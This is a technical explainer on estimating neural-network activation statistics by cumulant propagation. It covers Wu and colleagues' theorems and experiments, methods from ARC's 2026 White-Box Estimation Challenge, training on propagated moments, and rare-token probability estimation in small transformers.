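In both cases the final matrix turns the last hidden layer's means into the estimate. The version for K = 2 always produces a valid covariance matrix, so it cannot produce the negative squares of the 2022 example. Versions for K ≥ 3 have no such guarantee.

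The two hidden ReLUs from the earlier example, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), have outputs a₁ and a₂. Suppose they feed a second hidden layer with one unit that computes max(a₁ − a₂, 0). This unit's preactivation has mean 0, so its estimated mean output is 0.399 times the preactivation's estimated standard deviation.

With K = 1, each first-layer unit has variance 0.341, so the variance of a₁ − a₂ is 0.682. With K = 2, the covariance of a₁ and a₂ is ½ × ½ × 0.6 = 0.15, which lowers the variance of a₁ − a₂ to 2 × (0.341 − 0.15) = 0.382. The true mean output is E[max(a₁, a₂)] − E[a₂] = 0.577 − 0.399 = 0.178.

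| Method | Variance of a₁ − a₂ | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| K = 2 | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Moment matching with the exact covariance | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| True values | 0.322 | 0.178 |

All three estimates are poor because the layer is so narrow. A correlation of 0.6 makes the second term of the covariance series important, and a₁ − a₂ is far from Gaussian. In a random first layer of 256 units, a typical correlation is about 0.06, so the second term is only about 2% of the first. Wu and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from the exact covariance formulas of Kuang and Lin for wide random networks.

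### Higher orders at lower cost

For K of 3 or more, the matrix step dominates the cost because it has to transform the whole array of order-K cumulants. The factorised version avoids storing this array. For K = 3, it uses three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns, and represents the third cumulants as

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Σₜ Aᵢₜ Bⱼₜ Cₖₜ, averaged over the six orderings of i, j and k.

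The matrix step now only replaces A, B and C with WA, WB and WC, which takes about n²J operations instead of n⁴.

This works because of how third cumulants arise. When three jointly Gaussian preactivations pass through an activation function, the largest diagrams are chains, in which unit i connects to unit j and unit j to unit k. Such a chain contributes

c₁(Zᵢ) c₂(Zⱼ) c₁(Zₖ) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) Cov(Zⱼ, Zₖ),

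a product of two matrix entries that share the index j, which already has the required form. Third cumulants inherited from earlier layers only need their rows rescaled. Each layer adds 6n new columns, so J grows in proportion to depth and the total cost grows with L². The estimate is the same as that of the basic version.

The table gives the leading term of Wu and colleagues' operation counts for ReLU networks. For comparison, one run of the network takes about 2n²(L + 1) operations.

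| K | Highest cumulants tracked | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | Covariances | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | Third cumulants and one fourth-order trace | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Fourth cumulants | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

In a deep enough network, the factorised version takes more compute than the other. For K = 3 and width 256, this starts at about 27 hidden layers when the next terms of the counts are included.

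The augmented version instead reduces the error by tracking the parts of the higher cumulants that take little extra computation. For K = 3, the basic version reduces the fourth cumulants to one number, while the augmented version keeps an n-by-n matrix whose (j, k) entry is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) over i. The error still falls like 1/nᴷ, but with a smaller constant. The two modifications can be combined.

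### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks of width n with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Let ε² be the target mean squared error for the estimated mean of each output, averaged over draws of the weights. The target may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- The basic version reaches an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
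- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised version reaches it in time of order n/ε², faster than sampling by a factor of n.

These are worst cases over the choice of target, and they arise because K must be a whole number. The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε², and the basic version then takes time of order nᴷ⁺¹. If ε² equals 1/nᴷ, this time is n/ε², which is a factor of n less than sampling takes. If ε² is slightly below 1/nᴷ⁻¹, the algorithm still needs order K, and this same time is almost n²/ε². For K of 3 or more, factorising reduces the time by a factor of n, to between 1/ε² and n/ε².

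The proof goes layer by layer and shows that the error in every estimated cumulant is at most of order n^(−K/2), so it covers the output's covariances as well as its means. With K = 2, the error in the covariance between two outputs is of order 1/n, while the covariance itself is typically of order 1/√n, so the relative error shrinks as the network widens. The experiments test only the estimates of the means.

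The theorems do not cover ReLU, the activation function in most of the experiments. The diagram sum has finitely many terms for a polynomial but infinitely many for ReLU, so extending the theorems would require proving that the dropped terms together are as small as each one is alone. Another obstacle is that ReLU's Hermite coefficients grow without limit as a unit's variance approaches zero. Wu and colleagues list conditions that they believe would be enough for general activation functions, but they have proved them only for polynomials.

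The theorems also treat depth as a constant. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalised error is at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. The ratio of depth to width also governed how much random networks differ between initialisations. The evidence for the conjecture is a heuristic argument and a test at width 256, in which the error grew roughly like Lᴷ in the deeper networks. The error of sampling, by contrast, does not depend on depth.

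### Results at widths up to 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, and K ranged from 1 to 4. For each setting, Wu and colleagues averaged the squared error over all outputs and five draws of the weights. The reference values, estimated from 2³⁴ samples per network, have a variance-normalised error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

At width 256, the comparison with sampling depended strongly on depth:

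- With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling.
- With 4 hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases more than 100.
- With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so a factor of 100 means either the same error with a hundredth of the operations or a hundredth of the error with the same operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, narrows the gap only a little, improving on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

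The conjectured error formula helps explain the result at 8 layers. Apart from constants, going from K = 3 to K = 4 multiplies the factorised version's computation by roughly n and its error by about L/n. Sampling with n times as many runs divides the error by n, so for the same increase in computation, sampling reduces the error about L times more. This difference matters far more at 8 layers than at 2. According to the theory, a wider network would restore the advantage, but the required width grows with depth. It is an open problem whether any sampling-free method can match sampling in very deep networks. The June 2026 contest uses networks of 32 layers.

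The estimates were also poor for narrow networks, especially deep ones, and sometimes got worse as K increased. The plots omit any result with a variance-normalised error above 10, which is ten times the error of using a single run as the estimate.

Wu and colleagues got similar results with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, at width 256, computing the Hermite coefficients by numerical integration. They added random biases to the tanh networks because without them every mean output is exactly zero by symmetry. The algorithm handles a bias by adding it to the estimated mean of the preactivation.

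All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the counts assume software that does not yet exist. An array of cumulants contains repeated values, because κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) does not depend on the order of i, j and k. The current code computes every copy, but the published counts include each value only once. In running time on a GPU, the algorithms still beat sampling at 2 hidden layers, but they generally did worse than the operation counts suggest, and ARC says they often lose to sampling. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect better software to close much of the gap, especially at large widths.

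### Rare events

To test the method on small probabilities, where sampling is weakest, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step function. Each unit then outputs 1 if its preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability that its preactivation exceeds 3. They compared the factorised version with K = 3 against sampling with a similar number of operations, or N = 5,695 runs.

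Here 1/N, the probability below which guessing zero beats sampling, is about 0.00018. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around two in a million. It remained the best of the methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, and beyond that point no method did much better than guessing zero. (The relative error here is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability, within groups of similar probabilities.)

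Two of the baselines help explain the result. The first estimated the mean and variance of the preactivation from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail. The second also estimated the third cumulant from samples, then applied the diagram formula to the step function. For probabilities below 1/N, the second baseline was more accurate than the first, and full cumulant propagation was more accurate than both. The third cumulant therefore carries useful information about the tail, and propagation estimates it better than sampling does. When Wu and colleagues propagated the mean and variance but assumed a Gaussian tail, they did about as poorly as the first baseline, so most of that baseline's error came from assuming a Gaussian tail.

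The method suits this type of rare event because preactivations in a wide random network are close to Gaussian, so a few cumulants describe much of the tail. Low-order cumulants may not be enough to estimate the probability of an event that depends on a few units acting together in an unusual way.

ARC is interested in such probabilities because estimates of them could be used in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss averaged over sampled inputs, so it may never encounter a rare but disastrous event. If the event's probability were estimated from the weights, training could still penalize the network for it.

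### Training on the estimate

This kind of training requires computing and differentiating a loss without samples. Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on a small distillation problem, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher with random weights. Both networks had 4 hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student, and took the same 16 Gaussian inputs. The loss was the mean squared difference between their outputs.

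For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss depends only on means, variances and a covariance:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

To obtain all of these at once, they combined the two networks into one larger network with no weights between its halves and gave both halves the same input. They then ran cumulant propagation with K = 2, differentiated the resulting loss and took 256 steps of gradient descent. For comparison, they also trained the student on random samples, using 36 inputs per step so that both methods needed about the same number of operations. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

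The student learned from the computed loss, but slightly less efficiently than from samples. One possible reason is that the guarantees apply only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. The computed loss also has no noise but is biased, and an error in the same direction at every step can accumulate. Sampling gives a noisy loss that is correct on average, so its errors partly cancel over many steps.

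## Networks 32 layers deep: the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran its contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The first prize phase used networks of 32 layers, four times the depth at which the estimators of Wu and colleagues had begun to do worse than sampling. At that depth, the best documented entries all ran the network on many inputs, but used those runs far more efficiently than plain sampling does.

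### The task and the score

An entry is a program that takes a network's weights and estimates every unit's mean activation over standard Gaussian inputs. As before, the networks have ReLUs, He-initialised weights and no biases. AIcrowd scores only the last layer, by the mean squared error of the estimates against reference values from about a billion random inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but the program's arithmetic counts against a fixed budget.

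| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Budget in operations | Budget in runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 65,500 |

The settings of the first two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), and those of the third from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last column is each budget divided by the amount one run uses. Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026, and Phase 2 closed on 17 October.

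The score, for which lower is better, is

mean squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used).

The score multiplies a method's error by the share of the compute budget it uses, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1 (0.5 in an early version of the rules). With N random runs, the error is σ²/N and the share of the budget is proportional to N, so N cancels above that minimum. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, skibidi toilet (2026) concludes that a sampler can improve its score only by making each run less variable or reducing the computation it needs. (Most participants published under usernames.) An analytic method that uses less than a tenth of the budget has its error divided by ten, but it often can't use the remaining computation to improve its accuracy.

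The error to beat at 32 layers was 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, the average for the grader's own sampling baseline on the public networks. This figure comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the participants' write-ups.

### Prizes and the public record

Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 offered $100,000. In each phase, a fifth of the money was for the best algorithmic contribution and the rest was for the best scores. The public leaderboards are provisional because the final rankings depend on networks that no participant has seen. As of early December 2026, neither phase's winners appear to have been announced, although a participant had given 15 November as the announcement date. The results below therefore come from the public leaderboards and participants' own measurements.

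The write-ups are a selected sample, because the prizes for best score give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. jamesrahenry cites amalgonim, who went through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all of them undocumented.

The methods behind the top Phase 1 entries are especially unclear. The two best entries had errors too low for any published technique to explain, and they disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescoring in August. The new leader, ednacob, has a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, nearly five times better than the best documented entry, but had published no method by then. Some entries may also have fitted the 50 public networks directly, a concern a participant raised in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*.

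During Phase 1, AIcrowd changed how it counted operations, so scores from different weeks are not always comparable. When it began counting each double-precision operation as twice a single-precision one, the score of the entry described in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* rose from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶. Mean squared errors are a safer basis for comparing methods because they did not depend on how operations were counted.

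### Moment matching at 32 layers

Gaussian moment matching takes about as much compute as 512 runs at width 256, and at 32 layers it is about as accurate as that many runs. jamesrahenry compared an analytic baseline with sampling using equal compute and found a median error ratio of 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. But the challenge's compute budget allows 65,000 runs. skibidi toilet measured an error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a low-compute version of the organisers' method, about a hundred times the error of sampling with the full budget.

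Most of this error comes from inaccurate means passed on from earlier layers. According to jamesrahenry, amalgonim tested this by replacing some of the propagated moments with their true values. The error was 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ with true variances and propagated means, but only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with true means and propagated variances.

The one-unit formula has an error even with exact means and variances, because the last preactivations are not Gaussian. When amalgonim applied it to measured means and variances, the error stopped falling at about 9 × 10⁻⁷, however large the budget. Averaging the activations directly over the same random draws was about 40 times as accurate, though this factor depends on the number of draws because only the direct average keeps improving. Including the true third cumulant lowered the formula's error limit about tenfold. The best result, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, came at fourth order,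 and higher orders made the estimate worse.

Propagating third cumulants from layer to layer helped much less. hyojun_kwon (2026), in *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, ran ARC's published algorithm on networks of width 256. Going from second to third order reduced the error by a factor of 46 at depth 4, 55 at depth 8, 8 at depth 16 and only 1.3 at depth 32. The third-order error grew by a factor of 11.8 from depth 16 to depth 32, whereas growth proportional to (L/n)³, as in the formula Wu and colleagues conjectured, would give a factor of 8. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at depths 16 and 32.

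Other participants found a larger benefit from the third order at 32 layers. The participant skibidi toilet reduced the error from 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with a version of the organisers' method that needed three times the budget. The 1.3 is therefore the low end of the published range. No participant got a competitive result from the unmodified algorithm.

In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, pscamillo (2026) found that moment matching overestimates the final means by nearly the same factor in every network. Multiplying all the estimates by 0.992 cut the error about threefold. This matched the accuracy of third-order propagation in pscamillo's tests, with a five-hundredth of the computation. A machine-learning model trained to predict the remaining error gave no usable predictions.

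The size of the improvement is plausible. The squares of the final means average about 0.9, so overestimating the means by 0.8% contributes about 0.008² × 0.9 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is most of the total error. Another participant later found almost the same factor, 0.9928, but nobody has derived it from the propagation formulas.

### Why the errors persist

hyojun_kwon's explanation is that nothing in the network damps an error in the mean. Suppose the estimated mean m of a preactivation is off by a small amount δ. The estimated mean activation is then off by Φ(m/s)δ, where s is the preactivation's standard deviation. Deep in the network, outputs vary little between inputs, so most units are almost always on or almost always off, and Φ(m/s) is close to 1 or 0. About half the errors pass through unchanged, and the next matrix, with its weight variance of 2/n, roughly restores their total squared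 size.

A percentage error in overall scale carries through later layers unchanged. If all the estimated means and standard deviations in a layer are 1% too high, the Gaussian formulas make every later estimate 1% too high. An overestimate of 0.025% per layer would therefore build up to 0.8% after 32 layers.

This also helps explain why better formulas for a single layer often failed. hyojun_kwon trained a replacement for the activation step that was 40% more accurate over one layer, but applying it repeatedly made the error more than a hundred times larger. Errors from different layers also partly cancel, so correcting one can increase the total error. jamesrahenry summarises an experiment by trim_qewas in which substituting the true variances into a tuned estimator made its answer 8.5 times worse.

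The second proposed cause is that units near the ReLU threshold switch on and off together. amalgonim attributed about 97.5% of the Gaussian approximation's error to the roughly 66 of 256 units whose mean preactivation lies within two standard deviations of zero. A sum of many such units would be close to Gaussian if they switched independently, but if they switch at the same inputs, the sum itself has a kink, which a covariance matrix does not capture. The team SOX observed that correlations between such units grow with depth.

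The evidence is stronger for accumulated errors in the mean than for joint switching. Exchanging true and propagated moments showed the effect of the mean errors directly, but no published test isolates how much error joint switching causes. amalgonim also found that the departure from a Gaussian that hurts accuracy arises at the first ReLU layer and does not grow afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with a cause that strengthens with depth.

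### Splitting the average into length and direction

Sampling estimates have no such accumulated bias, and participants found several ways to make them more efficient. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team's switch from its analytic estimator to an improved sampler, which scored 23 times better.

One improvement uses the scaling property of ReLU networks without biases, whose activations grow in proportion to the length of the input. Write the input as x = ru, where r is its length and u is a unit vector that gives its direction. For a standard Gaussian input, r and u are independent, so

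E[f(x)] = E[r] · E[f(u)], with E[r] = √2 Γ((n + 1)/2) / Γ(n/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and E[r] is 15.984 for n = 256. Only the average over directions remains to be estimated. Splitting off the length removes only about 5% of the variance at this depth. The split is more useful because it turns the problem into an average over a sphere, for which mathematicians know unusually good sets of points.

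### 66,048 directions

A spherical design is a finite set of directions that gives the same average as the whole sphere for every polynomial up to some degree. At least four entries used the same design. It consists of 129 bases, each with 256 mutually perpendicular unit vectors, plus the opposite of every vector, for a total of 2 × 129 × 256 = 66,048 directions. Two vectors from different bases always have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16. One basis is the coordinate axes, and the others come from Kerdock codes, which are sets of sign patterns from coding theory.

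To check the fourth moments, start with the sphere. For any unit vector v, the product x·v is a standard Gaussian, so its fourth moment is 3. Splitting x into length and direction gives 3 = E[r⁴] E[(u·v)⁴]. Since r² has mean n and variance 2n, E[r⁴] = n² + 2n, and therefore

E[(u·v)⁴] = 3/(n(n + 2)) = 3/66,048.

Now let v be a vector of the design and add up (u·v)⁴ over all 66,048 vectors u:

- v and −v contribute 1 each, and the other vectors of the same basis contribute 0.
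- The other 128 bases contain 65,536 vectors including opposites. Each contributes (1/16)⁴ = 1/65,536, which makes 1 in total.

The sum is 3, so the average is 3/66,048, as on the sphere.

This calculation covers only directions v in the design, but it implies that all the design's fourth moments match the sphere's. Let D be the array of the design's moments E[uᵢuⱼuₖuₗ], and S the corresponding array for the sphere. The sum of the squared differences between their entries is ⟨D, D⟩ − 2⟨D, S⟩ + ⟨S, S⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding. Each of these products is an average of (u·v)⁴ over pairs of directions and equals 3/66,048, so the sum is zero and D = S. The second moments then match too, because the vectors have length 1, and the odd moments are zero because the vectors come in opposite pairs. The design is therefore exact for every polynomial up to degree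 5.

At degree 6, its average is about 35 times too large because the vectors v and −v alone contribute 2 to the sum. Any set of this size that includes opposites has nearly the same problem. A design exact at degree 6 would need at least 43 times as many directions.

A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so the design removes only part of the error. skibidi toilet estimates that about 36% of the variance comes from polynomial terms of degree up to 5. The rest of that entry's gain came from exact corrections in the first two layers and from reduced computation. The sign patterns allow a fast transform that cuts the first layer's computation by a factor of 64, and the program skips most units that rarely switch on. On 100 fresh networks, the entry used 41% of the compute budget and had an error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 2.5 times lower than plain sampling with the full budget. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical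 Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reached a similar error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the same directions.

Choosing better directions in advance would gain little. According to jamesrahenry, the participant kaileh57 proved that, in the infinite-width theory, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on this design's expected error by more than 0.024%. Adapting the weights to each network could help much more. In an experiment by andrei_bulzan, weights chosen with knowledge of the answer removed about 80% of the error on outputs held back from the fit, but the best weights found without it removed only about 1%.

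### Using analytic means to correct a sample

An analytic estimate too inaccurate to compete with sampling can still improve it. Let X be a final activation and let Y be some other quantity from the same runs. If the mean of Y is known, one can replace the sample average X̄ by

X̄ − β(Ȳ − E[Y]).

If the sample average of Y is too high, the sample average of X probably is too, and the second term corrects for this. The estimate remains unbiased, and with the best β its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Statisticians call Y a control variate.

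In the contest, Y can be the activations of an earlier layer, which each run computes anyway, and moment propagation supplies their mean. hyojun_kwon found that the result depends heavily on which layer is used. The first layer's mean is known exactly, but its activations correlate so weakly with the output that the variance fell only by a factor of about 1.2. The next-to-last layer would give a factor of 110 if its mean were known exactly. With the available analytic mean, it did worse than plain sampling, because an error b in E[Y] shifts the estimate by βb regardless of the number of runs. Layers 5 to 8 were the best compromise, with a factor of 2.4.

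Control variates and spherical designs partly duplicate each other. The design already averages every polynomial of the input up to degree 5 correctly, so if Y is such a polynomial, Ȳ − E[Y] is zero and the control variate corrects nothing. Intermediate layers can still help. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined the 66,048 directions with an analytic estimate of layer 9. jamesrahenry reports that this correction cut the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%) and helped on 34 of the 50 public networks.

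*Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*, by Team SOX, uses moment propagation to sort units into those almost always off, those almost always on, and those that are uncertain. The program can drop the units that are off and treat the units that are on as linear, which leaves most of the sampling for the uncertain ones. The team warns that the method does not transfer easily to other architectures.

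Several entries, including pscamillo's, avoided sampling. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* describes a method trained on a large collection of random networks. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* modifies cumulant propagation by compressing the fourth cumulants and fitting some coefficients. On 30 networks, this version had 77% less error than the third-order algorithm, but about eight times the error of the estimate from 66,048 directions.

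| Phase 1 method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Moment matching times 0.992 (pscamillo) | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Modified cumulant propagation (Team Puffi) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling with a control variate (hyojun_kwon) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sorting units, then sampling (Team SOX) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
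| 66,048 directions (skibidi toilet) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 66,048 directions with a control variate (Team Puffi) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the entries ran on different sets of networks and the error on a single network can change several-fold when the same directions are rotated.

ARC had expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling, but in the documented Phase 1 results the best algorithms used it. Spherical designs beat random sampling, but that alone does not make them a success for mechanistic estimation. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) notes that carefully spaced inputs often do this without being mechanistic. The paper also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, which makes it very likely that mechanistic estimators cannot always strictly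 outperform sampling. The counterexample does not affect ARC's weaker principle that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as sampling.

### The wider, shallower phase

For Phase 2, the organisers made the network four times as wide and half as deep, explicitly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, the change should reduce the error relative to the variance of one run by a factor of 64 at second order (K = 2) and 512 at third order (K = 3).

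The change did favour analytic methods. 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the organisers' covariance propagation 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. Moment matching now scored three times better than sampling, after scoring about ten times worse in Phase 1. 504aldo's third-order method reduced the error almost 90-fold, from 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Further improvements brought its score to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, which was more than 200 times better than plain sampling and placed it around tenth in September.

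Much of 504aldo's work went into reducing the computation, because the published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Each ReLU layer creates new third cumulants, and all later layers transform them. By the last layer there are 15 of these contributions, and leaving out even one made the error about four times as large. The contributions occupy fewer dimensions as they pass through more layers, so 504aldo compressed those that had passed through more than four and used fast matrix multiplication for the rest. This reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget.

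Tracking the fourth cumulants in full would also have taken too much computation. 504aldo approximated their relevant part as a multiple of the covariance matrix, with one multiplier per layer, which halved the error. The multipliers came from a fit to eight public networks and have no theoretical derivation, so they may need refitting for networks of other shapes.

Sampling could still improve an analytic estimate that uses little compute. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling, and scored 24.85% below its baseline. This is close to the 25% reduction expected in theory if the two errors are unrelated. At a tenth of the budget, the sampling error is about three times the analytic error a, so the mixture has an error of 0.75² a + 0.25² × 3a = 0.75a, the lowest of any mixture of the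 two.

In September, the leading entries had errors of 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ using about 15% of the budget, so their scores were roughly half of 504aldo's. Their methods were unpublished, but they are unlikely to rely on sampling alone, since they scored more than 400 times better than plain sampling and the best documented sampler in Phase 1 was only about 8 times better. 504aldo could not match both their accuracy and their budget use with any known form of cumulant propagation, and guessed that they represent the higher cumulants differently.

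## Trained networks: when the weights are no longer random

Every network in the contest had random weights, and the guarantees of Wu and colleagues apply only to such networks. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another.

The matrix step remains exact after training. The activation step introduces errors because it omits terms that are reliably small only when the weights are random.

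The covariance of two first-layer preactivations is a sum of n products of weights, each of order 1/n. With random weights, the products mostly cancel, so the covariance is only of order 1/√n. If training gives the products the same sign, they can add up to order 1 without any single weight growing. Higher cumulants can grow in the same way. ARC expects specific high-order deviations from a Gaussian to matter much more in trained networks, but its algorithm tracks only the lowest orders.

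### Two units that always fire together

A network with three hidden units shows both ways in which the activation step can fail. Let x be a standard Gaussian, and let the first hidden layer contain

a = max(x, 0) and b = max(2x, 0).

Both units are on exactly when x is positive, and b is always twice a. The second hidden layer has one unit, max(a − b, 0). Since a − b = −a is never positive, this unit always outputs 0, so its true mean is 0.

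The one-unit formula takes the mean and variance of a − b. The mean is −0.399, and the variance depends on how the method treats the covariance of a and b.

| Method | Variance of a − b | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance ignored | 1.704 | 0.345 |
| First term of the covariance series | 0.704 | 0.172 |
| Exact covariance (moment matching) | 0.341 | 0.086 |
| True values | 0.341 | 0 |

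The first error is in the covariance. The two preactivations have a correlation of 1, so the later terms of the series do not shrink, and its first term gives 0.5 instead of 0.682. The exact formula corrects this, but the Gaussian approximation introduces a second error. A Gaussian with mean −0.399 and variance 0.341 is positive about a quarter of the time, but a − b is never positive. Correcting for the third cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.086 to 0.051, and also correcting for the fourth lowers it to 0.041.

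In a wide random network, averaging over many units would remove most of the second error. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is 1.64 for the output of a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian preactivation. It falls to 0.10 for the sum of 256 independent units like this one, but stays at 1.64 for the sum of 256 copies of the same unit.

The Gaussian approximation fails when a preactivation depends mainly on a few quantities, however many units carry them. Strong correlation alone is not enough. Fischer and colleagues, in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, point out that pairs of units can be perfectly correlated without invalidating a Gaussian description. For example, if the 256 units form 128 independent pairs of copies, the skewness of their sum is still only 0.145.

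Fischer and colleagues also derive conditions under which the approximation holds in a wide trained network. Roughly, the weights must stay of order 1/√n, and the units of the next layer must receive nearly uncorrelated combinations of the activations. These conditions allow the weights to move far from their initial values, but ordinary training does not enforce them.

### Training on means and covariances

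The same paper contains an early test of how much a network can learn from low-order moments alone. Its starting point is that the mean squared error needs nothing else. If the outputs for one class of inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the target for that class is t, the expected loss is

E[ |y − t|² ] = |μ − t|² + tr(Σ).

One can therefore train the network without passing individual images through it, by computing the mean and covariance of each class of training images, propagating them through the network with Gaussian moment matching, and adjusting the weights to reduce this loss.

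Fischer and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using networks with one to four hidden layers of 100 units and the activation function z + ½z². They tested all the resulting networks on real images:

- Networks trained on real images in the usual way classified about 94% or more correctly.
- Networks trained on artificial images, drawn from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance for each digit, did 2.4 percentage points worse.
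- Networks trained on the propagated moments did 3.3 points worse.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the images with Gaussians. Also treating the hidden layers as Gaussian lowered accuracy by only another 0.9 points.

Higher cumulants also mattered at the input. In an artificial task with two classes that had the same mean and covariance, training on those two moments alone gave chance performance. Adding the input's third cumulants, in the first layer only, brought performance close to the 96% that ordinary training achieved.

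On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the networks trained on moments did slightly better than those trained on images, with 37.6% accuracy against 34.8%. One possible reason is that the moments came from all 50,000 training images, while each step of ordinary training used only 100. Both accuracies are low compared with those of networks designed for images.

Classification accuracy can be high even when the propagated moments are inaccurate, because it depends only on which class scores highest. Training on propagated moments may also favour weights for which those moments are accurate. A more direct test compared predicted and actual output distributions on a problem with two inputs, using 50 networks of each size. The mismatch was larger after training than before, but still modest. This result and the small errors of moment matching on a trained digit classifier with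 noisy inputs suggest that two moments can describe the typical behaviour of a small trained network fairly well.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Rare events are a harder test of the Gaussian approximation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators of how often a trained transformer outputs a particular token, using models with one, two and four layers. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and here it outputs the token with the highest logit. The inputs are random sequences of independent tokens, such as pieces of Python code followed by a colon.

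For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and input type, but gave each estimator only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce a given target token even once.

Two of the estimators extrapolate from typical behaviour. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, samples the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and fits a Gaussian to estimate how often the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition works with the activation vector just before the final matrix. It splits each sampled vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder uncorrelated with it, then treats the two as independent. Pairing every first part with every remainder turns 65,536 samples into 4.3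 billion artificial ones. Uncorrelated parts are independent if they are jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

The other two estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, and weight each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using the model's gradients. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find effective combinations of tokens.

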